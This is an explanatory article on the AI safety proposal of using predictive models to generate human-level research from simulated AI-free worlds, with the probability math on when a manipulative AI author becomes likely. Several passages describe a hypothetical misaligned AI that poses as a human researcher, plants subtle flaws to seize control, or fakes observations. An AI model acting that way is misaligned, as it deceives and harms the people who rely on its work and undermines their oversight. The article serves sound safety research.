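# The human-level limit on what AI predictors can produce from worlds without advanced AI

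## What predictors of AI-free worlds are, and what limits their output

A predictive model is an AI system that estimates what comes next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start out as predictive models that developers train on enormous amounts of text to estimate how a document continues. One proposal in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, is to use a far more accurate predictive model only to predict what people would write in a world without advanced AI. Someone looking for a cure for a disease, for example, could ask it for the paper that medical researchers would publish after ten more years of work.

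The restriction to human authors is a safety measure. Text by an unknown AI may serve that AI's goals, whereas text by human researchers is probably about as trustworthy as the research people already rely on. But the restriction also limits what a user can get, however accurate the model becomes, because a world without advanced AI can plausibly contain only work that people could do.

### Origins of the proposal

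The idea took shape in 2022 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss the risks of AI. Evan Hubinger, a researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, had asked about a language model that predicts the world well and is prompted to write as Alice, an apparently helpful researcher. He wanted to know whether further prompts could reveal if Alice is deceptive. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, first suggested setting traps, in which the prompt describes a world where a harmful AI would have an easy route to power, to see whether Alice takes it.

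In his second suggestion, Jermyn dropped Alice and had the model predict ordinary human researchers. In the world he described, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its economic output on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. These arrangements last two thousand years. In 4000, researchers announce a textbook with a solution, and others spend a century checking it. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the model continues from there.

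In a follow-up that July, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn (2022) judged this second approach the more promising because he doubted that any number of traps would guarantee a trustworthy Alice. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose (2022) credits the underlying strategy to a writer known as Janus. That September, in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) worked out how the danger grows as the requested world becomes less probable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) combines this work and gives the usual definition of the ceiling.

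### What a predictor does

In this literature, a predictor is a model that outputs what it expects an observer to see, rather than acting to bring something about. Hubinger and colleagues explain the idea with cameras, an example they take from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The correct prediction is an image of a diamond whether the diamond stays where it is or a thief steals it and puts up a screen showing a picture of it. The model may contain information that distinguishes the two cases, but its output does not reveal it.

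For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training text. People do things and write about them, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter part of it. To predict this text well, a model needs some account of the world that produced it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that modelling only the author would not be enough, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They think a model would more likely represent an author's immediate environment in detail and distant events roughly than simulate the whole Earth.

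They also assume that a predictor is myopic, meaning that each output is the best prediction available at that point, regardless of whether it makes later predictions easier. A myopic predictor would not seize computers to forecast better, unless it were predicting an agent that would do so. Whether today's models fit this description after developers train them further is a separate and partly empirical question.

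### How a condition selects a world

By default, a predictor outputs typical text. To get something more useful, the user adds a condition, which is an observation that the predictor takes as given. The simplest condition is a prompt, although further training can sometimes have the same effect. Lucassen and Hubinger describe how someone might ask for a world in which governments cooperate on alignment. The user would start the prompt by writing the press statements, news articles and research publications one would expect to find on that world's internet. The user would then add a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and the model would write the paper.

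In principle the prediction has two steps. The predictor first reasons backwards, from the condition to the states of the world that could have produced it, and then forwards, from those states to the text that would follow. In symbols:

P(text | condition) = Σ P(text | world, condition) × P(world | condition)

The sum runs over all the worlds the model can represent. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each world, P(world | condition), is proportional to P(condition | world) × P(world). A world therefore has a large weight if it was fairly probable to begin with and makes the condition likely.

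The backward step can reach into the past. If a news report says that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, then the treasure is very probably in the ground today. What the predictor infers also depends on what it has learned already, as Hubinger and colleagues show with a report that Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. A model that has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead. (In a forum discussion of the paper, one of Hubinger and colleagues cautioned that this backward reasoning is a way of thinking about predictors. The authors do not expect to find it as a literal mechanism inside a model.)

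A condition is therefore different from a goal. Jose describes the difference in terms of likelihood and optimality. Asking for a world with a lot of paperclips yields someone who buys them at a shop, because that is the most ordinary way for the observation to come about, and it doesn't require a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. This tendency towards ordinary explanations is a large part of the proposal's appeal. It becomes a problem when a user wants something extraordinary, since the most probable explanation of an extraordinary observation may be one the user did not intend.

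### Why one cannot simply rule out AI

A predictor accepts only observations as conditions, so a user cannot directly add the condition "there is no advanced AI", which is a fact about the world. Similarly, a user can supply a picture of a diamond in a vault, or a newspaper article reporting that the diamond is safe, but not the fact that the diamond is there. Labels attached to the text, such as a date or a web address, have the same problem, because somebody could have faked or mistyped them.

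The user can supply observations that make advanced AI less probable. Hubinger and colleagues mention a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, and a long slump in AI research. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough researchers alive to carry on. Each of these lowers the probability of advanced AI in the predicted world, but not to zero, because a sufficiently capable AI that already existed in secret could arrange for the same reports to appear. "AI-free world" is therefore shorthand for a world in which the predictor, given such observations, assigns advanced AI a low probability.

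### Why the predicted authors should be people

A predictor outputs text like that which the most probable author would write, so the output reflects that author's aims. If the author is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, the text may be written to manipulate its readers. Jermyn's follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, describes an AI that poses as a human researcher and publishes what looks like excellent alignment research. The work contains a subtle flaw, and whoever builds on it gives the AI control. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest that an AI might do this because it anticipates that people in other worlds will run such predictions and act on what they read.

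None of this requires the predictor to be especially powerful. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person who earnestly tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would do. Taking that person's advice would be unwise, even though the person is only human. For planning purposes, the researchers assume that reading a prediction of such an AI's text is always fatal. Much of their argument follows from this cautious assumption.

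As AI systems improve, a request for excellent work is more likely to lead to an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have been between exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues found a small hint of the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When they had it write an essay on the future of AI, it ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." They note that OpenAI's further training of the model may have encouraged this.

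Removing all AI-written text from the training data would not solve the problem either, because a hidden AI could influence what people write.

Self-fulfilling predictions are also a reason to exclude benign AI systems. If a model forecasts a fall in share prices, for example, investors who read the forecast may sell, which makes prices fall. If the predicted world contains other predictors, their outputs may depend on one another in the same circular way, making it very hard to control which self-consistent outcome the model outputs. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI.

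They consider keeping AI in the predicted world and asking only that it be aligned, which would remove the human-level limit. But the user would then have to describe a method of building aligned AI that the predictor rates as likely to work, and anyone who had such a method could use it directly. They think this condition is more useful as a backstop, in case some AI remains in the predicted world despite the user's efforts to exclude it.

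### The levels of output

Removing AI from the predicted world also removes everything that only an AI could have produced. How much this limits a user depends on how far the work they need exceeds everyday human work.

The lowest level is the work of the median person, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as roughly what a user can request without special precautions. The work of the best individual is a good deal higher. Jermyn tried to reach that level by describing what a character named Alice had already done. In one of the prompts in *Conditioning Generative Models*, Alice has proved 132 theorems, all listed with their proofs. This makes it very likely that she is a capable mathematician, but since people had already solved all these problems, it cannot make her much better than the best of them. Jermyn therefore wrote another prompt, in which Alice has solved 47 open problems, and three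 proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. This prompt sets no obvious upper limit on her ability, but the same report would also appear in a world where Alice is an AI that has seized power and deceived the researchers. Jermyn's partial remedy is for the user to ask Alice for some of the proofs and check them.

The human ceiling, which Hubinger and colleagues call "max human", is above the level of the best individual. It covers any task that some group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. The group can be hypothetical, and larger, better funded and better organised than any real institution, so the ceiling is well above anything that a single laboratory has achieved. The definition is rather loose, because the argument does not depend on the five-year figure, and Jermyn's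 textbook took two thousand years.

No conceivable human society could do work beyond the ceiling. Asking for such work almost guarantees that the predicted author is an AI, and no choice of condition changes this, because the work has no possible human explanation.

The ceiling limits the content of the work, not how quickly a user gets it. If a model can output in a week what a thousand scientists would need five years to write, the result is still within human reach, and it may be extremely valuable. But Hubinger and colleagues accept that their approach stops working once models become capable enough. They hope that the first models able to transform society will have abilities below the ceiling, and that people can use those models to align the next ones. This can succeed only if some work between the level of the median person and the ceiling would substantially reduce the danger from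 AI.

### The ability of the model and the level of its output

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training on human writing does not prevent a model from becoming more capable than people. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. A person can easily write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting the primes must factor the product, which is much harder. Similarly, scientists report the result of an experiment after running it, but a model trained on their paper has to predict that result.

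A predictor of human text also reproduces human errors. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which mistakes they will make, and who includes those mistakes when she plays them. She is not as error-prone as the person she plays. Similarly, if the condition points to a mediocre chemist, a perfect predictor will output mediocre chemistry, even if it could do much better. Making the model more capable brings its output closer to what the predicted people would write, but doesn't make it better than their work.

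Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that the training task keeps rewarding ability past the human level, but objected that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to how well a particular system will learn it. That depends on the system's design and resources. The objection is fair, but the distinction between ability and output still holds. A model's ability may be above or below that of the people it predicts.

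The list of primes shows an exception. A model that could complete the line would output the factors of a large number, which may be more than any human reader could work out from the product. It can do this because the person who wrote the line already knew the factors. Such exceptions require someone in the predicted world to have the answer already by an easier route. Nobody has a finished solution to the alignment problem in that way, so the level of research output depends on what the predicted people could discover.

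The model's own ability sets a second limit, and the lower of the two determines what the user gets. Describing a brilliant research team in the condition does not give a weak model the team's insights. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it generated an introduction stating that the report would give a full solution and outlining its contents. The new condition changed the predicted author, and with it the tone and ambition of the text, but it could not supply a solution that the model was unable to work out.

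Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise users to stay at what they call the capability elicitation frontier, where a request requires exactly the ability the model has. A more ambitious request makes the model more likely to predict what an AI author would write, and it may not improve the work.

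## Choosing alignment work that human-level output can advance

The most ambitious thing a user could ask for is a complete solution to the alignment problem, one that would work even for a superintelligence. The argument for accepting the human-level limit relies mostly on the smaller goal of aligning the next generation of AI systems, which can then help align the generation after that.

### Why human-level research might be enough

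Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued for this smaller aim in 2022. He proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system that people can trust enough to let it speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many more things at once. Leike also thought that judging a research idea is often easier than having one, so people could pick the best of a hundred proposals, or of a million. OpenAI set up a team around a similar plan in 2023. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike discussed the team's four-year goal of building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

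In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could therefore also build an alignment MVP and use it to help build the superintelligence. People might also manage to build an alignment MVP when they could not build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, so this route could work in some cases where unaided people would fail.

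A predictor of human text meets only part of Carlsmith's definition of an alignment MVP. It could in principle output research as good as top experts', but an alignment MVP can also run an experiment, see it fail and try something else. A predictor only outputs text, so its user has to run the experiment and add the result to the next condition, or find another AI system to do so.

Even so, the first useful requests could be modest. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a single researcher, given that this person is in a good mood and slept well the night before. Researchers are far more productive on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of one person's best days could help a great deal with brainstorming, designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code. People have good days all the time, so the condition gives the predictor little evidence of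 a hidden AI. Users would also learn how conditions work in practice before relying on them for larger requests.

### What a user can take from a predicted world

A plan can fail in the predicted world and still help the user. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger point out that the predicted people only have to write a solution down, not carry it out. A plan that would produce a working theory of alignment but leave no chance of using it would be a terrible policy in reality but excellent to predict. In the nuclear war that Hubinger and colleagues consider, for example, the surviving alignment researchers could probably do very little with their findings, but a user could apply those findings in a world that had no war.

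The difference also works against the user, who can collect only text. If a plan's main achievement is an international agreement or a generation of well-trained researchers, predicting its success does not give the user the agreement or the researchers. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest asking for a text that preserves some of the value, such as an instruction manual for the policy campaign that worked or a long interview with a great researcher. Neither is a full replacement, because the manual describes how to persuade officials in a world that may differ from the user's in important ways, and the interview contains only what the researcher can put into words.

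Published papers also leave out things that people could have written down. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study of AI agents that do alignment research, that scientists usually publish what worked and skip the promising ideas that failed. A user who requests only the final paper may spend months retrying ideas that had already failed. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a future predictor could also output what a camera pointed at a researcher's desk would show. If so, it would make sense to request notebooks and meeting records too.

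### Which kinds of work a user can check

How much a user gains from human-level text depends on how well they can tell whether it is right. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divide research tasks into crisp ones, where people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, and fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

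Code is mostly crisp. The user can run it, and a mistake in a training script will often show up quickly.

Designing an experiment is partly fuzzy, because a user can run the proposed experiment and see the result but must still decide what it implies. Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous AI the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it does, so they measure substitutes, such as how a model behaves in honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues regard inferring real behaviour from such substitutes as one of the hardest judgements in the field.

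Theoretical work ranges from proofs to something close to philosophy. Carlsmith counts mathematics as "normal science", along with physics and biology, because people have strong, established ways to evaluate it. He contrasts this with conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it and on which they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. A theoretical paper on alignment may contain both. For instance, a reader can check that a theorem about "honest" systems follows from its definitions and still be unsure whether the paper's definition of honesty matches what people mean by the word.

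Criticising arguments looks like a particularly good use of human-level output, because people can often confirm a specific flaw once it is pointed out, even if they could not have found it themselves. A mistaken objection wastes a few hours, whereas an overlooked flaw in an argument that a system is safe could be disastrous. Scientists already use AI in this way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, these scientists typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. If a predicted critic finds no flaw in an argument, the argument may still have one.

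Alignment research may not be short of ideas, although brainstorming is easy to request. Leike wrote in 2022 that his team had many more ideas and projects than people to pursue them, and Wen and colleagues made the same complaint in 2026. The value of more ideas therefore depends on how quickly someone can test them.

### Measured results of automated alignment research

Recent experiments have measured what AI systems can contribute when testing is fast. The experiments used agents, which act and receive feedback, so they provide little evidence about whether predictors are safe. But they show how far research at roughly human level can go on some alignment problems.

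Wen and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels data, and a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best achievable score − teacher's score)

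The best achievable score is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means that the strong model, trained on the weak model's labels, scores no better than the weak model. A PGR of 1 means that it scores as well as it would with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on data about which chat responses people prefer. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared results through a forum. They reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best worsened results on code. When the team tried one of the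 leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic stresses that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt. A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed, averaged over three to five tests. The average was calculated so that a method scored zero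 unless it improved on every test. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The leading method for each problem also improved behaviour on a further test that the agents had never seen.

The human researchers in this study are the closest available comparison to a predictor that supplies research proposals. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to write 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not test an idea and then revise it. The team then implemented the ideas faithfully. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

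Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could learn from failure and their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that one more written proposal from an experienced researcher adds little when an AI system already knows the field and can easily test its own ideas. It doesn't show that human research was useless to the agents, since they had all read a survey of the existing literature. Nobody has measured what a long research programme by a large group would add.

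Wen and colleagues saw something similar during development. Their agents made much less progress with a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance than when they formed ideas while experimenting. Many of the pooled ideas sounded principled but did not work, and too many were alike. Giving each agent a different but vague starting point helped considerably. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from assigning five agents different human ideas, so the evidence on this is mixed. When ideas can be tested quickly, though, a user probably gains little from detailed plans that nobody has tried.

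In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by a standard index. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of models can help align the next, but the early version had already had some training on alignment-related data, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The researchers have not tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

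### When ideas arrive faster than tests

Other sciences give some indication of what happens when AI makes ideas easier to produce. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift towards safer questions. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports for *Scientific American* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog had grown. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted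 frequent users of AI, and it records what people said about their work rather than what they discovered.

The value of a source of ideas depends more on the backlog of untested ideas than on the hours it saves. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and has a hundred waiting. A predictor that adds a thousand more of the same quality will not change what the laboratory learns that year. It would help if it could identify the ten most worth testing or reduce the resources each test needs.

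Google DeepMind describes a case that shows how useful good ranking could be. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the result, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent made by the company. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own hypothesis ranked first. Having that answer at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise it immediately only because he had already done the experiments. Someone starting the project would still have needed to test the five explanations.

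Alignment researchers have an advantage over microbiologists because they can run many of their experiments entirely on computers. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. This advantage may shrink as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an AI works independently for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs. When tests require this much time, a user should ask the predictor for better tests before asking for more methods. Wen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their agents, and expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

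### Telling good research from plausible research

Some of the most important questions may have no adequate test. Leike's plan assumes that people can recognise good alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt this. They argue that AI systems doing alignment research, even with no hidden agenda, could lead people to deploy a dangerous system because their work would contain systematic errors that reviewers miss. In physics, later experiments usually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. In alignment, people might discover the error only when a system they had judged safe causes a disaster.

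Predicted human research would have the same weakness, since an accurate predictor reproduces people's mistakes. But Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, and some of those reasons apply less to a predictor of human text.

One reason is that when developers reward an AI for work that human judges like, the errors that remain are the ones judges tend to overlook. Training a pure predictor rewards it for matching what people write, so it does not create this pressure towards overlooked errors, but a careless condition can bring it back. Lucassen and Hubinger give the example of asking for a paper whose alignment solution three particular researchers have approved with high confidence. Such a request favours both correct papers and papers with a mistake that all three would miss.

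AI agents also make mistakes that people would not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is being watched for deception. A perfect predictor of a competent human would rarely do this, but a real model is imperfect and may make mistakes that no human author would.

They also fear that AI systems will produce arguments that no human can follow. Work at or below human level should avoid this problem in principle, but its actual readers may still struggle, especially if they are a small team with a few weeks to evaluate five years of writing from a large imaginary institute.

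A predictor has no obvious advantage against errors that many papers share. If a user requests ten papers and all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would. The papers may share the assumption because they come from the same model, or because most human researchers believe it.

Carlsmith suggests beginning with work that people can evaluate. He thinks that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, and that AI systems could use it to develop and test better ways of judging the rest of the field. For example, researchers could choose questions that only experts can answer and measure which forms of assistance help non-experts reach the right conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend such experiments, but they are less confident that existing methods will be enough. Many of these methods break a hard question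 into smaller ones, some of which will still require difficult judgements. This gives users of a predictor a good reason to request evaluation methods early and put off conceptual work that nobody yet knows how to check.

### Whether people could find a full solution

Better judgement will not help if the problem is too hard for people. Leike accepted in 2022 that humans might be unable to find a once-and-for-all solution. Carlsmith considers a worse case, in which no amount of work by top-level researchers would be enough even to align the intermediate systems that might finish the job. A predictor asked for a full solution would then output either a mistaken human paper or the work of a hidden AI. If the problem is this hard, Carlsmith thinks developers could either refrain from building superintelligence or try to enhance human researchers, for instance through whole brain emulation (running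 a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Human-level research could still be valuable if it produced convincing evidence of this difficulty, since that might persuade developers to stop.

People might also be capable of solving the problem but run out of time. Carlsmith takes this possibility very seriously and offers no answer beyond making the time and paying for the work. A predictor's speed could help, but Hubinger and colleagues expect very little time to remain once a model can predict a full solution, because others will soon have similar models and may use them less carefully. They therefore recommend using each generation of models for whatever alignment research it can already do, instead of waiting for one that could write the whole solution.

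## Calculating how improbable a request can be before it stops being believable

Modest requests are also easier to believe. If a user asks for a competent paper on a familiar topic, ordinary researchers are by far the most likely authors. If the user asks for a perfect solution to alignment that appears next year, ordinary researchers are very unlikely to have written it, so stranger explanations become more plausible. In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn gives this as an example of a dangerous request, because it greatly raises the chance that an AI has taken over and is only pretending to have solved the problem. He thinks it would be fairly safe to ask for a world where researchers spend more of their time on the most important parts of alignment.

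This problem is hard to avoid because a user who wants better work than usual has to describe something more unusual, which makes every other explanation that fits the description more likely.

### How excellence becomes evidence of an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of chess in 1990 and 2022 shows how this works. Suppose, using invented figures, that computers play one in every hundred games in a large collection, and that one human game in 10,000 reaches some very high standard. If computers are weak and reach that standard once in a million games, the odds are 9,900 to 1 that a game that good is human. If computers improve until nine in ten of their games reach it, they play about 99% of the games at that standard. A game picked at random from the collection is still almost certainly between people, because computers play only one in a hundred.

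Research could change in the same way, so a condition that points to a brilliant person in one year may point to an AI a few years later. As AI systems write more, any given text also becomes more likely to have been written by one.

### A general bound on the risk

There is a simple limit on how much a condition can increase a risk. Let E be the condition and let "bad" be anything the user wants to avoid, such as an AI author. By the definition of conditional probability,

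P(bad | E) = P(bad and E) / P(E)

The probability that the world is bad and also meets the condition can't exceed the probability that it is bad. Therefore

P(bad | E) ≤ P(bad) / P(E)

If the model gives a bad world a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the condition a probability of 1 in 100, the risk after adding the condition is at most 1%. If the condition also has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. The bound holds regardless of what an AI author would do or want.

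Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a closely related result in 2015 for a design she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a range of actions, weighted for example by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of picking from the whole range, and picking from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times as high. This is because choosing from the top tenth, for instance, makes any single action at most ten times as likely. If a bad world has a cost of 1 and any other world has a cost of 0, and E means "in the top fraction q", Taylor's result becomes the bound above, with q in place of P(E).

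The guarantee is useful because it covers harms that nobody has thought of. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) contrasts this with a system that always takes the highest-scoring action, which may conceal unlimited harm. The same is true of a system that maximises a mixture of its score and its similarity to human behaviour, since it also tends to settle on one action. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score, but Carey points out that her result assumes hidden effects can only be harmful. If ordinary actions can also do enormous hidden good, selecting the top tenth might keep most of the harm and lose the good that used to offset it. The bound on P(bad | E) avoids this complication because it limits only how often the world is bad.

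Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, connected Taylor's work to predictors by noting that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to have a predictor write as a good person attempting a task, draw many samples and keep the best. He was disappointed with the result. Keeping the best of a thousand samples takes a thousand times as much computation, but it selects no more strongly than halving the range of possible outputs ten times. It also moves the output away from what ordinary people do. The best of many samples from a biologist might be that biologist's work on the best day of their life, or the work of a better biologist than any alive today, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying predictor to the extent that it is more powerful.

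One reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* defended quantilizers by arguing that they are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, not safer than a predictor. The same reader worried less about selection than about whether the starting range was safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. It found that models that appear safe when researchers take one answer per question gave harmful answers to many of the same kinds of questions when sampled repeatedly, even though nobody tried to trick them. These were ordinary harmful answers, not the work of an imagined superintelligence, but they show that P(bad) can be above zero even when a few samples contain nothing harmful.

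The bound is usually too weak to help with real prompts. Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, observed that a prompted language model resembles a quantilizer whose q is the likelihood that a person would write that prompt. The probability of any particular 500-word news report is astronomically small, so dividing by it gives a bound far above 100%. This overstates the danger, because the exact wording is very improbable whether or not a hidden AI exists. A report is evidence for a hidden AI only to the extent that it would be more likely in a world with such an AI than in a world without one.

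### The worst case

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger use worst-case assumptions to calculate how improbable a request can be before it stops being believable. They divide predicted worlds into natural ones and ones with a manipulative AI, meaning a misaligned AI that arranges events or texts to influence whoever reads the prediction. They assume this AI can anticipate what users will ask for and make any condition come about.

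Let n be the probability the predictor gives to a natural world before the user adds a condition. Let c be the probability that the condition would come about in a natural world. Natural worlds that meet the condition then have a total probability of n × c. Every manipulative world meets the condition, so these have a total probability of 1 − n. The chance that the predicted world is natural is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

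P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose n is 0.99, so that out of 10,000 worlds, 9,900 are natural and 100 contain a manipulative AI. If c is 0.1, the condition holds in 990 natural worlds and all 100 manipulative ones, so the predicted world is natural with a probability of about 91%. If c is 0.01, the condition holds in only 99 natural worlds, and the probability falls to about 50%. If c is 0.001, it holds in about 10 natural worlds, and the probability falls to about 9%.

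The results depend just as strongly on n:

| Probability of a natural world before the condition (n) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

If a user wants a one-in-a-hundred event and will accept a 1% risk of a manipulative author, the model must therefore initially assign a probability of about 99.99% to a natural world. Each further tenfold reduction in c requires a tenfold reduction in the initial probability of a manipulative AI.

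The general bound is exact in this case because every bad world satisfies the condition. A user could still misread the bound, because P(E) is the probability of the condition across all worlds, including manipulative ones, and so can never fall below 1 − n. With n at 0.99 and c at 0.001, a model's estimate of P(E) should be about 1.1%. This looks much better than one in a thousand, but most of that 1.1% comes from worlds in which an AI brought the condition about.

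### The floor on safe requests

The two explanations are equally likely when c equals (1 − n) / n, the odds of a manipulative AI before the condition, which sets a floor on how improbable the condition can be. Hubinger and colleagues write that if the condition is less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence, the user should expect the superintelligence's output. Additional reports about the future don't remove this floor, since such an AI could fake those too. The chance that an AI arises later, during the predicted period, is additional to the chance that one already exists.

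Lucassen and Hubinger argue that a 50% chance of a fatal result can be acceptable, because they compare a prediction with whatever the user would otherwise do, which might also end in disaster. Their rule is never to use a condition whose probability, c, is below the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that the alternative succeeds. If n is 0.99, the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99. The minimum for c is then about 1% if the alternative has an even chance of success, about 9% if it would succeed nine times in ten, and about 0.1% if it would succeed one time in ten.

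The same comparison can favour predicting a plan over carrying it out. When n is 0.99, a plan with a 1% chance of working in reality (c = 0.01) has about a 50% chance of yielding a natural prediction in which it worked. By Lucassen and Hubinger's formula, prediction has the better odds whenever c is below 2 − 1/n. At n = 0.99, that includes any plan with less than about a 99% chance of working, but if n is below one half, carrying out the plan is always better. The calculation favours prediction by assuming that reading about a natural success is as good as having one. Lucassen and Hubinger describe their rule as an outer limit, and they think anyone who went near it would need extraordinary confidence in their own forecasts.

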